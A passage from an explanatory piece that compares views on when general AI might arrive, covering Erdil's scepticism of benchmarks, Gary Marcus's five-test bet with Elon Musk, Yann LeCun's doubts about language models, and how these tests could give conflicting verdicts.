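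Erdil doubts how much benchmark scores measure, so a rise in scores alone gives him no reason to shorten his timeline. On his view, evidence from ordinary work should matter more, and the rapid growth of AI companies' revenue may be the strongest such evidence so far.

Marcus dismissed *AI 2027* as fiction, but he has said what would prove him wrong. In 2022 he offered Elon Musk a $100,000 bet that general AI wouldn't exist by the end of 2029, with five tests:

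- Watch a film and explain what is happening and why.
- Read a novel and reliably answer questions about it.
- Work as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen.
- Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from an ordinary description.
- Turn mathematical proofs written in ordinary language into a form that a computer can check.

Marcus would lose if AI passed any three. These are unusually clear terms for a sceptic, though "competent" and "reliably" leave room for dispute.

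Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (September 2026) quotes Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, calling large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. His claim is about method, so he and people with short timelines could both be right if another kind of system reached general AI in 2028. The clearest evidence against him would be a language model that learned an unfamiliar job from experience as well as a person does.

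These tests are so different that AI could pass one person's and fail another's. A company might replace its AI researchers in 2027 with a system that can't cook or follow a film, which would fulfil Lifland's forecast but wouldn't make Marcus lose his bet. Or Marcus could lose because AI passed his tests on films, novels and proofs, while people still made every important decision in AI research.
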